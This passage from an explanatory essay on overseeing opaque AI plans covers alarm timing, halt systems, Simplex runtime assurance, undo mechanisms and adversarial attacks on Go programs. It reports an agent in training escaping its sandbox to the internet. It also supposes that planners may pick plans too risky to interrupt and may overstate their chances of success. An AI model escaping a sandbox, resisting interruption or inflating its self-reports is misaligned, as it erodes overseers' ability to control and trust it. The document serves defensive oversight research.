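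Many effects are not known to be good or bad. An overseer who did not expect an air conditioner's hot exhaust would have to decide whether it was harmless without knowing what it was for, which is the same problem that strange actions pose. Effects can also come too late or go unmeasured. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with TrajAD, examined 31,135 agent runs that had passed an automatic check of the outcome. It labelled 9.3% of them as anomalous, for reasons such as ignoring an error or changing an outside system before resolving an important uncertainty.

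That doesn't make actions a better basis for stopping a plan. One of the study's categories is a firm commitment on weak evidence, and a sound step would look the same if nobody could see the reasons for it. Detectors without special training also flagged 42% to 50% of the runs in a test set where 14.8% were labelled anomalous. After training on labelled runs, a small model flagged 18.2% and caught 81% of the anomalies, so about a third of its alarms were still false.

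A strange action is more useful as a guide to which effects to measure than as evidence of a fault. If an agent unexpectedly writes to a customer database, the overseer can compare the records with a saved copy without first working out why the agent did it. Checking a sound step wastes little effort, so the check is worth doing even if only one strange step in forty is a fault.

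## Stopping in time and falling back safely

An alarm helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a fault begins at time zero. The monitor takes time *d* to notice it (the detection delay), the overseer takes time *c* to decide what to do, and stopping the plan takes time *a*. If nobody can undo the harm after time *h*, the alarm is useful only if

*d* + *c* + *a* < *h*.

All four times vary between faults, so the condition should hold in slow cases, not just on average. Setting a monitor to raise fewer false alarms usually makes *d* longer. Even a fast monitor is useless if deciding or stopping takes too long.

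This happened at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, when an AI agent in training reached the public internet from a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked its access. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports the company's timeline. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the acknowledgement counts as the decision, *d* was about 12 minutes, *c* was 3 and *a* was about 147.

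Suppose the agent could have done something irreversible after 30 minutes. When the staff member acknowledged the alert, 15 minutes would have remained, which is plenty of time to press a working stop button. But stopping the run took more than two hours, so a better monitor would not have helped.

In an aircraft, there can be only a few seconds to intervene. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him by radio to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At the F-16's average speed of descent, more than 900 feet per second, the three calls took about four seconds. The instructor had noticed the problem and decided what to do almost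 at once, but only the student could pull the aircraft up, and he was unconscious.

At about the time of the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Three more seconds of the dive would have used up nearly all of that height. The instructor knew what the student had been trying to do, but that didn't help. The system only had to predict that the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

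### When a person can be in the loop

Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system doesn't have that feel when the alarm goes off. She therefore considers manual shutdown usable only if the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening.

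If there is less time than that, operators can sometimes gain time by using responses they have practised until they can carry them out without thinking. They need frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and a machine has to take some of the actions if the emergency requires more than a person can complete in time. When a failure develops within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge accepts only a reliable automated response, whatever it costs.

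An overseer may never work out what an opaque plan is doing. A person can still help decide whether to stop it if the decision doesn't depend on understanding the plan. For example, the overseer could decide beforehand to stop if losses pass $10,000, so that the person on duty only has to check that the figure is correct.

Bainbridge also distinguishes between ways of responding to a failure:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, shut down automatically.
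- If it isn't, as with an aircraft in the air, stabilise the process instead.
- If fast failures would have unacceptable costs and no reliable automatic response is possible, don't build the process.

An overseer can apply the last rule without understanding the plan. If the plan could cause a disaster within seconds and there is no automatic way to prevent it, the overseer should not let the plan start, however good the planner's record is.

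### Halting a model's output

Most computing jobs are easy to stop, with little loss. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a research job. The system is one of the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published later that month. According to a Japanese news report on that post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

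A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the halt works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

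With a halt like this, the September run would have ended within 13 minutes of the agent's first success, instead of about 162. Nearly all of that time would be detection delay, so a faster monitor would now help much more than a faster switch. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would shorten the total by less than 5%.

Refusing output prevents an agent from choosing new actions, but it can't recall a message the agent has already sent. A program the agent started on another computer might also keep running, since it may no longer need the model. Refusing by default is sensible only because a research job can wait. If the model were flying an aircraft, a fault in a halt system with the same design would cause a crash.

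### The Simplex architecture

When stopping is dangerous, something has to take over. *Runtime assurance* is the general name for systems that watch a controller while it operates and override its commands when necessary to keep the system safe. The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple backup that people trust. It works as follows:

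1. Engineers write down what must never happen, such as a car hitting a wall.
2. They choose a backup controller, such as one that brakes as hard as possible, and work out the *safe set*. This contains the states from which the backup can avoid the bad outcome from then on.
3. Each time the advanced controller proposes a command, a switch predicts the state that the command would lead to.
4. If that state is in the safe set, the switch passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

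If *x* is the current state, *u*₁ the advanced controller's command, *u*₂ the backup's command, *f* the prediction and *S* the safe set, the rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) amounts to

*u* = *u*₁ if *f*(*x*, *u*₁) ∈ *S*, and *u* = *u*₂ otherwise.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

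Suppose a car is 80 metres from a wall and moving at 30 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. The driver accelerates by 3 metres per second every second, and the switch checks ten times a second. At the first check, the switch predicts that the car will next be 77.0 metres from the wall and need 76.5 metres to stop, so it allows the command. At the second check, it predicts that further acceleration would leave the car 73.9 metres from the wall and needing 78.0 metres to stop. The switch therefore brakes while the car is still 77.0 metres away, and the car stops about half a metre from the wall.

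If the car starts in the safe set, it stays there. When the switch lets a command through, it has already checked that the next state is in the safe set. When the switch uses the backup instead, the next state is also in the safe set, because the set contains only states from which the backup can keep the car safe. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

The proof holds however the advanced controller chooses its command, even if it chooses at random. To calculate the safe set, engineers need to understand the car, the brakes and the wall, but they don't need to understand the controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safety check therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. They still want some confidence in the controller itself, and do not intend runtime assurance to replace that confidence.

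The backup controller can be opaque too. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation. They prove the overall system safe without using any internal information about either controller. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

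A backup also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup might circle in airspace known to be clear. A spacecraft might move to a safe orbit. The backup should work differently from the controller it replaces, since *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate components remain vulnerable to the same design faults. A second copy of an AI model would therefore be a poor fallback for the first.

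### Why it is harder outside physical systems

The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system. If the road is icy, the car needs more than 75 metres to stop, and the switch will brake too late. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that methods for calculating a safe set in advance do not generally work for complex systems with many variables, and that they may find only a small part of the true set. In that case, the switch interrupts the advanced controller when nothing is wrong. Engineers can instead simulate the backup from each predicted state as the system runs, but the further ahead they simulate, the more measurement errors matter.

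Only two variables matter for the car, its speed and its distance from the wall. An agent that negotiates contracts can't rely on such a short list, and no equation predicts how the other side will respond. There may also be no backup, since a company that has announced a merger, for example, can do nothing equivalent to braking.

Some useful safe sets outside physics are simple, though. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory, who went bankrupt because his machine kept making bottles nobody would buy, could have calculated one. Suppose he has $500,000, production costs $50,000 a month and closing the factory would cost $200,000. If he counts unsold bottles as worthless, he can run the machine for six months without sales and still afford to close. He doesn't need to know why the machine makes so many bottles. The calculation fails if the machine can sign contracts that make closing more expensive,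 so he would have to check, before each contract took effect, that he could still afford to close.

Even when switching to a fallback prevents a disaster, it may leave the plan unable to achieve anything. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work focused mainly on the vehicle itself, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The paper adds a check on whether a high-level command still lets the vehicle complete its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. To use this check on an unfamiliar plan, someone would first have to find the right checkpoints, which is also the difficulty with milestones.

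### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's data centres used a planner that surprised its overseers but still worked safely. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first used neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment, and reported in 2016 that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The operators learned new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load across more machines instead of fewer, but carrying them out by hand took too much effort.

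*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a DeepMind system that controlled cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the one that would use the least within its safety constraints. One operator was amazed that the system learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Someone who knew only the usual settings might have mistaken the colder water for waste.

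Several layers of protection surrounded the system:

- It rejected any action that it was not confident about.
- It checked the remaining actions against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's own control system then checked them again against a separate set.
- Monitoring continued while the actions took effect. If the system violated a safety constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes.
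- The operators could leave AI control at any time and return to the conventional rules.

DeepMind measured a 12% improvement in energy used per unit of cooling at launch, and about 30% nine months later, compared with before the system took control. Such a comparison can include the effects of other changes, and savings also depend on the site. Luo and colleagues (2022) measured savings of about 9% and 13% when they tested a similar approach at two commercial facilities. DeepMind also chose to give up some savings for safety by restricting its system to a narrow operating range.

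The operators could allow surprising settings because they already knew which temperatures were acceptable, could measure them, and had a conventional fallback. A large building also warms up more slowly than a diving aircraft loses altitude. But this planner was only mildly opaque. Once the operators saw the colder water, they could understand why it saved energy, and the planner could adjust only equipment they knew well.

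### Undo and damage confinement

If an overseer can't speed up an alarm, they can sometimes delay the point at which harm becomes permanent, which increases *h*. If a copy of a file remains for 30 days after an agent deletes it, the overseer has most of a month to notice. Holding outgoing emails for half an hour gives the overseer less time, but without the hold, an email would be irreversible as soon as the agent sent it.

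In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a system in which a software agent acts first and a person then judges the result. They think this is often easier than judging the agent's code beforehand, and compare it to tasting a cake instead of checking its recipe. They acknowledge that for an audit report, it may be better to check the process.

GoEX can undo an action in two ways. In *versioning*, it keeps the earlier state, for instance by leaving a database transaction open until the user confirms it. This guarantees that the user can go back, but it slows the system down, and other users may have to wait. In *reversal*, a language model writes a second action to cancel the first. Other users can carry on working, but the second action may be wrong. For databases and files, GoEX tries both actions on a small copy to check whether the second cancels the first. For web services,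 it records whether a reversal worked, so the model should fail at most once with each kind of action, though even one failure may be unacceptable for an action such as a bank transfer.

Versioning suits opaque plans better than writing a reversal for each action, because an overseer can restore yesterday's database without knowing what the agent did to it or why. To write a reversal, someone has to know exactly what the original action changed. Patil and colleagues note that even undoing a Slack message takes more than a general command to delete messages, because the command may need to specify how many to delete.

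Restoring an old state also removes whatever other people have added since. For example, a company that returns to yesterday's database loses today's orders. Patil and colleagues suggest grouping actions between checkpoints, so that a user can undo one part of the work without undoing everything. Grouping helps less the longer a fault goes unnoticed, because more of the later work depends on the faulty part.

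If an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues fall back on *damage confinement*, which means limiting what the agent can reach. An agent that may read emails but not send them can't send one to the wrong person. GoEX decides which accounts an agent needs by looking for the name of a service in the user's request, a fairly crude method. A more recent design, *Agentao* (2026), grants access according to the task, the type of operation and its possible side effects. It refuses an action when the agent's authority to take it is unclear.

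### Committing resources in stages

The overseer can also hand over money, access or equipment a little at a time, and check the plan before each new instalment. Suppose a plan costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of failing and returning nothing. If the overseer pays everything at the start, the expected loss from failure is $300,000.

Now suppose the overseer pays in four equal instalments, with a check before each of the last three, and each check catches a failing plan half of the time. A failing plan then costs on average

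$250,000 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) ≈ $469,000,

so the expected loss falls to about $141,000.

Checks also stop some good plans. If each check wrongly rejects a sound plan 5% of the time, about 14% of sound plans never finish, and the overseer loses both their profits and the money already spent on them. With these numbers, paying in stages is worthwhile only if a successful plan would earn less than about $1.1 million in profit. Above that, false alarms lose more money than the checks save, so the overseer needs better checks or fewer of them, unless failure could do harm beyond losing the investment.

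Instalments, like budgets, are a poor fit for a plan that needs a large investment before it shows any results.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Suppose an agent is moving a company's database to a new server. It copies the data, deletes the original, and then directs the company's software to the copy. If an overseer halts the agent just after the deletion, the software will look for a database that no longer exists, a problem the agent's next step would have fixed. An overseer who doesn't know the plan sees only that the records have vanished, so the alarm is likely to go off at the worst moment to stop. Removing a suspected fault can also make matters worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

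Let *K* be the cost of stopping now, *L* the cost of letting a faulty plan continue, and *p* the probability that the plan is faulty. If continuing a sound plan costs nothing, the overseer should stop when

*pL* > *K*.

In the database example, suppose *L* is $100,000. Before the deletion, stopping costs perhaps $1,000, so the overseer should stop if the chance of a fault is above 1%. After the deletion, stopping might cost $50,000, so the overseer should stop only if the chance is above 50%. A strange step from the inventive planner in an earlier example had a 2.5% chance of being faulty, which would justify stopping before the deletion but not after it.

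An overseer of an opaque plan may not know *K*. One remedy is to require the planner to mark *stopping points*, states from which a known procedure can return everything to normal, and to have someone else test that procedure before the plan starts. After an alarm, the plan continues to the next stopping point unless waiting is clearly worse. This adds a waiting time *w* to the condition for a useful alarm:

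*d* + *c* + *w* + *a* < *h*.

If the stopping points are ten minutes apart, *w* can be as long as ten minutes, so this approach can't help with a fault that does permanent damage in five.

Patil and colleagues suggest making a whole task *atomic*, so that either every step succeeds or the system returns to its initial state. This would solve the problem for the database, but it requires restoring the initial state, which nobody can do for a patient midway through surgery or a half-demolished bridge.

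The Simplex architecture avoids the problem by never allowing the system into a state from which the backup can't recover. But this rules out some very good plans. If a club player had to be able to take over from a chess program at any moment without losing, the program could never give up its queen for a winning attack that the player couldn't finish, because the player would lose if they took over partway through. Restricting a planner to plans people can safely interrupt makes it less useful, as does restricting it to plans people can follow.

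An overseer could allow a plan to include a stretch where stopping is dangerous, but should check for problems before that stretch begins, while stopping is still safe. The overseer should also limit how long such stretches may be. Without a limit, a planner that benefits from not being interrupted has a reason to choose plans that are always too dangerous to stop.

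## Evidence from superhuman moves in Go and chess

The best Go and chess programs make plans that even champions cannot follow, but their goal is known and each game has a clear result within hours. Games are therefore a good test of how much an observer can tell about an opaque plan while the program is carrying it out. They are also an easy test, because the experts watching know the rules, the goal and every move so far.

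In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. The stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

The strongest programs choose their moves using two estimates and a search:

- The *policy estimate* gives each possible next move a probability of being played.
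- The *value estimate* is the probability of winning from a given position.
- The *search* tries out sequences of moves before the program commits to one. It uses the policy estimate to decide which moves to explore, and the value estimate to judge the positions they lead to. Programmers measure its size in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

The value estimate is a form of *self-assessment*, the planner's running estimate of how likely its plan is to succeed. An overseer who can't follow a program's moves can still read this number and could stop the plan when the number falls.

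### Two suspected mistakes

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from childhood to use shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose this move. One commentator checked the screens for a mistake.

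*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects accounts from people who were there. David Silver of DeepMind recalls that Go players suspected the person placing AlphaGo's stones of making a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who had helped to build AlphaGo, was watching in London with colleagues, and they spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be, unsure how the game would go. The builders understood the move no better than the commentators did, as Vinge's principle would predict. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

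In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 impressed the commentators, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Hassabis explained that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87 (NPR, 2016). AlphaGo had therefore played four moves, from 79 to 85, before its estimate reflected the mistake. AlphaGo eventually resigned.

Observers suspected AlphaGo was in trouble in both games but were right only in the second, and even then they may have been wrong about the reason. According to *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016), the professional player Michael Redmond reviewed the game and concluded that Lee's brilliant move didn't work, because a correct reply would have refuted it. The next day, DeepMind's team was still trying to understand why AlphaGo had gone wrong.

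Suppose an overseer could have stopped AlphaGo and let a human professional take over. A rule to stop whenever experts suspected a mistake would have interrupted a winning plan in game 2. A rule to stop when the value estimate fell below 50% would presumably have allowed Move 37, but it would have reacted about eight moves late in game 4. If move 79 had already lost the game, even an alarm immediately after it would have been too late.

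### Famous moves are the ones that worked

Move 37 shows that a sound move can look like a blunder, but not how often this happens. Hassabis points out in the Google Arts & Culture piece that anyone can play an original move by choosing at random, and that a move counts as creative only if it is also effective. Collections of creative moves therefore leave out the strange moves that failed.

When AlphaGo played Move 37, about 325 points on the board were empty. If a model of human play gives ten of these points 99% of the probability, at most 100 of the other 315 can have a probability of one in ten thousand or more, the figure given for Move 37. A program that chose at random would therefore play a move the model considers less likely than Move 37 about two times in three, and nearly all of those moves would be bad. To decide how far to trust AlphaGo's surprising moves, an overseer would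 have to count the failures as well as the famous successes.

In poker, too, a good strategy can look like bad play. In 2017, the program Libratus beat top professionals partly by making huge bets, sometimes around $10,000 when there was only about $100 to win. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, its developer Noam Brown said many experts had ignored this strategy because they associated it with weak players who bet everything for no reason. Each evening, the researchers gave the professionals a log of every hand the program had held that day, including the cards it had kept hidden. Studying these logs overnight didn't let the professionals catch up with the strategy during the match.

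A simple rule about what a good player must protect can also fail. Diplodocus, a program from Meta AI, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. Playing as England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, which meant it could not build new units. It later fought back and finished in a very strong position. A monitor with a rule that England must never lose its homeland would have stopped this plan. Dharna and colleagues suggest that such programs pursue the best average result, while human experts keep a wider safety margin. A plan may therefore be sound even when an overseer correctly judges it to be unusually risky.

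### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

A program can be better than every human without being good in every position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats strong opponents, from perfect play, which chooses a best move in every legal position. Researchers can test for perfect play in small games such as Connect Four, where a program can calculate the best moves exactly, but not in full-sized Go.

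Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training another program to beat it. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, and did so during its search to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not inspect the network's weights.

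The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, then passed too, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which found another way to win. The second adversary builds a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it all at once.

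With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at this setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. But the adversary is a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

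An expert on the team analysed one of the adversary's wins in detail. KataGo was using 1,600 visits per move.

| Move | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 10 | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passes 90% |
| 20 | The adversary starts the small group that will end up inside the ring |
| 74 | The adversary begins to surround KataGo's stones |
| 189 | KataGo misses its last chance to save the ring |
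| 298 | The game ends |

KataGo's early confidence was reasonable, because the adversary had opened badly and a strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage. But after move 74, the danger grew for more than a hundred moves and KataGo did not respond properly. At move 189, it could still have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

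### Self-assessment as a warning signal

In the games the adversary won, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. A monitor tracking this estimate would therefore have raised an alarm, but usually too late to save the ring of stones.

A fall in self-assessment is still a good reason to look more closely. AlphaGo's estimate fell when it was losing, and so did KataGo's. A high estimate is much weaker evidence that all is well, because the planner may be missing the problem. KataGo learned its value estimate by predicting the results of games against itself, in which rings like these are rare. An estimate can be accurate on average over such games but badly wrong in a new kind of position, and an overseer who wants novel plans is likely to meet new kinds of position often.

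A planner that picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning can also overestimate that chance. Suppose ten moves each give a true 50% chance of winning, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 65% on average, because a move is more likely to be picked if its chance was overestimated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Searching further ahead reduces it only to the extent that the estimates at the end of the search are more accurate.

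Wang and colleagues tested whether more search would help KataGo in ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits instead of 1,600, it found a winning move in eight of them. They also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost despite using a million visits, and it didn't find a correct move in any of them, even with a billion visits. Having a planner search longer before it reports its chances is therefore worthwhile, but it can't be the only check.

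An overseer could also compare value estimates from two programs. The adversary's estimate changed more slowly than KataGo's and was less confident, so someone who saw both would have had an earlier reason to doubt KataGo's 99% estimate. But the adversary had trained on exactly this kind of game, and few overseers will have a second program with such relevant training.

Training also rewarded these programs for value estimates that matched the results of games, so they gained nothing by exaggerating. A planner that can continue only while its reported chances of success are high may overstate them.

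### What a weaker observer can see

The KataGo games show that an overseer doesn't always need to be as good as the planner. A novice would lose almost every normal game against KataGo, but could have warned it about the ring. It matters more that the overseer doesn't make the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose a planner's self-assessment misses 100 serious faults. An identical copy of the planner will probably miss them all too, while a much weaker observer who recognises 30 of them can raise 30 useful alarms.

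Other superhuman programs would not have been much better as monitors. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which are low rates but remarkable for such a weak player. A human expert on the research team then learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to beat Leela Zero and to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked version of KataGo on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. The programs shared this weakness although they had different developers, but their training was similar.

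Ordinary caution can help an observer who doesn't clearly see the danger. At one stage in its training, the adversary used an earlier trick that worked well against later versions of KataGo but less well against a weaker, early one. Wang and colleagues think this was because the early version made more defensive moves when it was far ahead. Many of these moves were unnecessary, but some happened to protect the stones the adversary was trying to capture.

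The same novice who saw that the ring was in danger might well have rejected Move 37. An observer needs only the rules of capture and a view of the board to see that a group is about to run out of empty points, but has to foresee much of the game to judge whether a shoulder hit on the fifth line is good. Overseers should probably ask weaker monitors narrow questions that need little foresight, such as whether a large group can still escape, rather than ask them to rate the planner's moves.

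People also recognise some dangers only when they see them. Players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Yet a person watching one of the games could have spotted the trap on the board. This is a good reason to monitor a planner during each plan, even if it has an excellent record.

### Attempts to fix KataGo

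Overseers could rely less on monitoring if known weaknesses were easy to remove. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with these rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others: nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a different type of neural network called a vision transformer.

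| Defence | Earlier attacks | New or retrained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | The original adversary never wins | Wins 65% against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, and 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Earlier adversaries win only a few per cent of games | One adversary wins 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096; another wins 42% at 65,536 |
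| Vision transformer | The original adversary wins 2.5% at 512 visits | Wins 78% at 65,536 visits |

Most of the reliable new attacks still used rings, with differences in size and shape that hardly matter to a human defender. A new trick, the "gift attack", led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attack with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

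Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the old and new types of network to help the program relate distant parts of the board. In tests based on 24 of the original adversary's games, this reduced the attack's chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, this improvement was against a known attack, and Tseng and colleagues had found that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack but hard to defend against an attacker who adapts. They expect defence to be harder still in open-ended tasks, because Go has fixed rules and a limited number of legal moves.

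An overseer who repairs a planner after each failure should therefore expect similar failures in slightly different forms. A monitor that checks whether any large group is running out of escape routes would cover all the ring attacks, including those that a monitor built to detect the shape of the first ring might miss.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, lost his first game against KataGo but won the next two (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). The conditions favored Shin, who had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to a Chinese report on the second game (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

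According to the same report, when an AI program starts a fight or ignores one of its own groups that looks unsafe, human opponents almost always assume that it has a good follow-up. In 2016, experts took a brilliant move for a mistake, but experts ten years later are more likely to make the opposite error. Assuming a good follow-up is sensible against a program that is usually right, but it would make an overseer slower to recognise a ring in danger.

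### Checking whether a planner agrees with itself

An overseer can sometimes prove that a self-assessment is wrong without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for related questions whose answers must fit together. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, its chance of getting through the group stage must be at least 50%. In general, for a model *f* and inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, a check has the form

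*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …),

where *P* is a relation between the inputs and *Q* is the relation that must then hold between the correct answers. If the model's answers break *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't identify which.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They used four checks:

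- Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.
- Swapping the two players' positions should not change the rating for the player to move.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change who is likely to win.
- Playing the program's own recommended move should leave the rating roughly the same.

The table gives the share of positions in which two ratings that should match differed by more than a given amount.

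| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped players | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they looked for them deliberately instead of sampling at random.

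The rotation check probably overstates how often the program is inconsistent in real games, because the researchers used random arrangements of pieces and recorded the largest difference among several versions of each one. For a monitor, the threshold matters more than the overall rate. An alarm set at 0.05 would go off for about one recommended move in five, and one set at 0.5 for about one in 3,300.

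These checks can run before each step of a plan, without an explanation of the strategy. If a planner reports a 70% chance of finishing by Friday and a 60% chance of finishing by Sunday, at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The overseer then has a reason to trust the planner's reports less and to measure the results independently, even without knowing yet whether the plan is failing.

However, a planner can be consistently wrong. If KataGo misjudges a ring the same way in every orientation, rotating the board won't expose the mistake. A better check would change something that shouldn't affect the result but does affect the planner's mistake. Wang and colleagues did this in one position by changing the colour of a single stone. This broke the ring, but it changed the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same. Many versions of KataGo still rated the two positions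 very differently. To design this check, the researchers had to know enough about Go to be sure the stone's colour barely mattered, and enough about KataGo to suspect that it misjudged rings.

### Learning from a program afterwards

Some moves that nobody can judge in advance become understandable later. Silver says that top Go players now study opening patterns that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, discovered by playing against itself. Poker professionals have adopted Libratus's huge bets. Lanctot cites 2023 research showing that human Go players had improved thanks to the creative moves of superhuman programs.

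In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues tried to teach such ideas deliberately. They looked for patterns in the internal activity of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that seemed new compared with human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the program. Four leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

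Four people is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The researchers also discarded any concept they could not teach to another program, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. But it does suggest that people can learn some superhuman strategies that are unfamiliar to them at first.

This kind of learning helps an overseer with the next plan more than the current one. Once players have studied Move 37, they can stop treating similar moves as mistakes, and may notice when a program plays one in the wrong place. If a planner uses the same new idea repeatedly, an overseer could study small, harmless trials before allowing larger ones. This approach doesn't work for a plan the planner will carry out only once.

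### What games leave out

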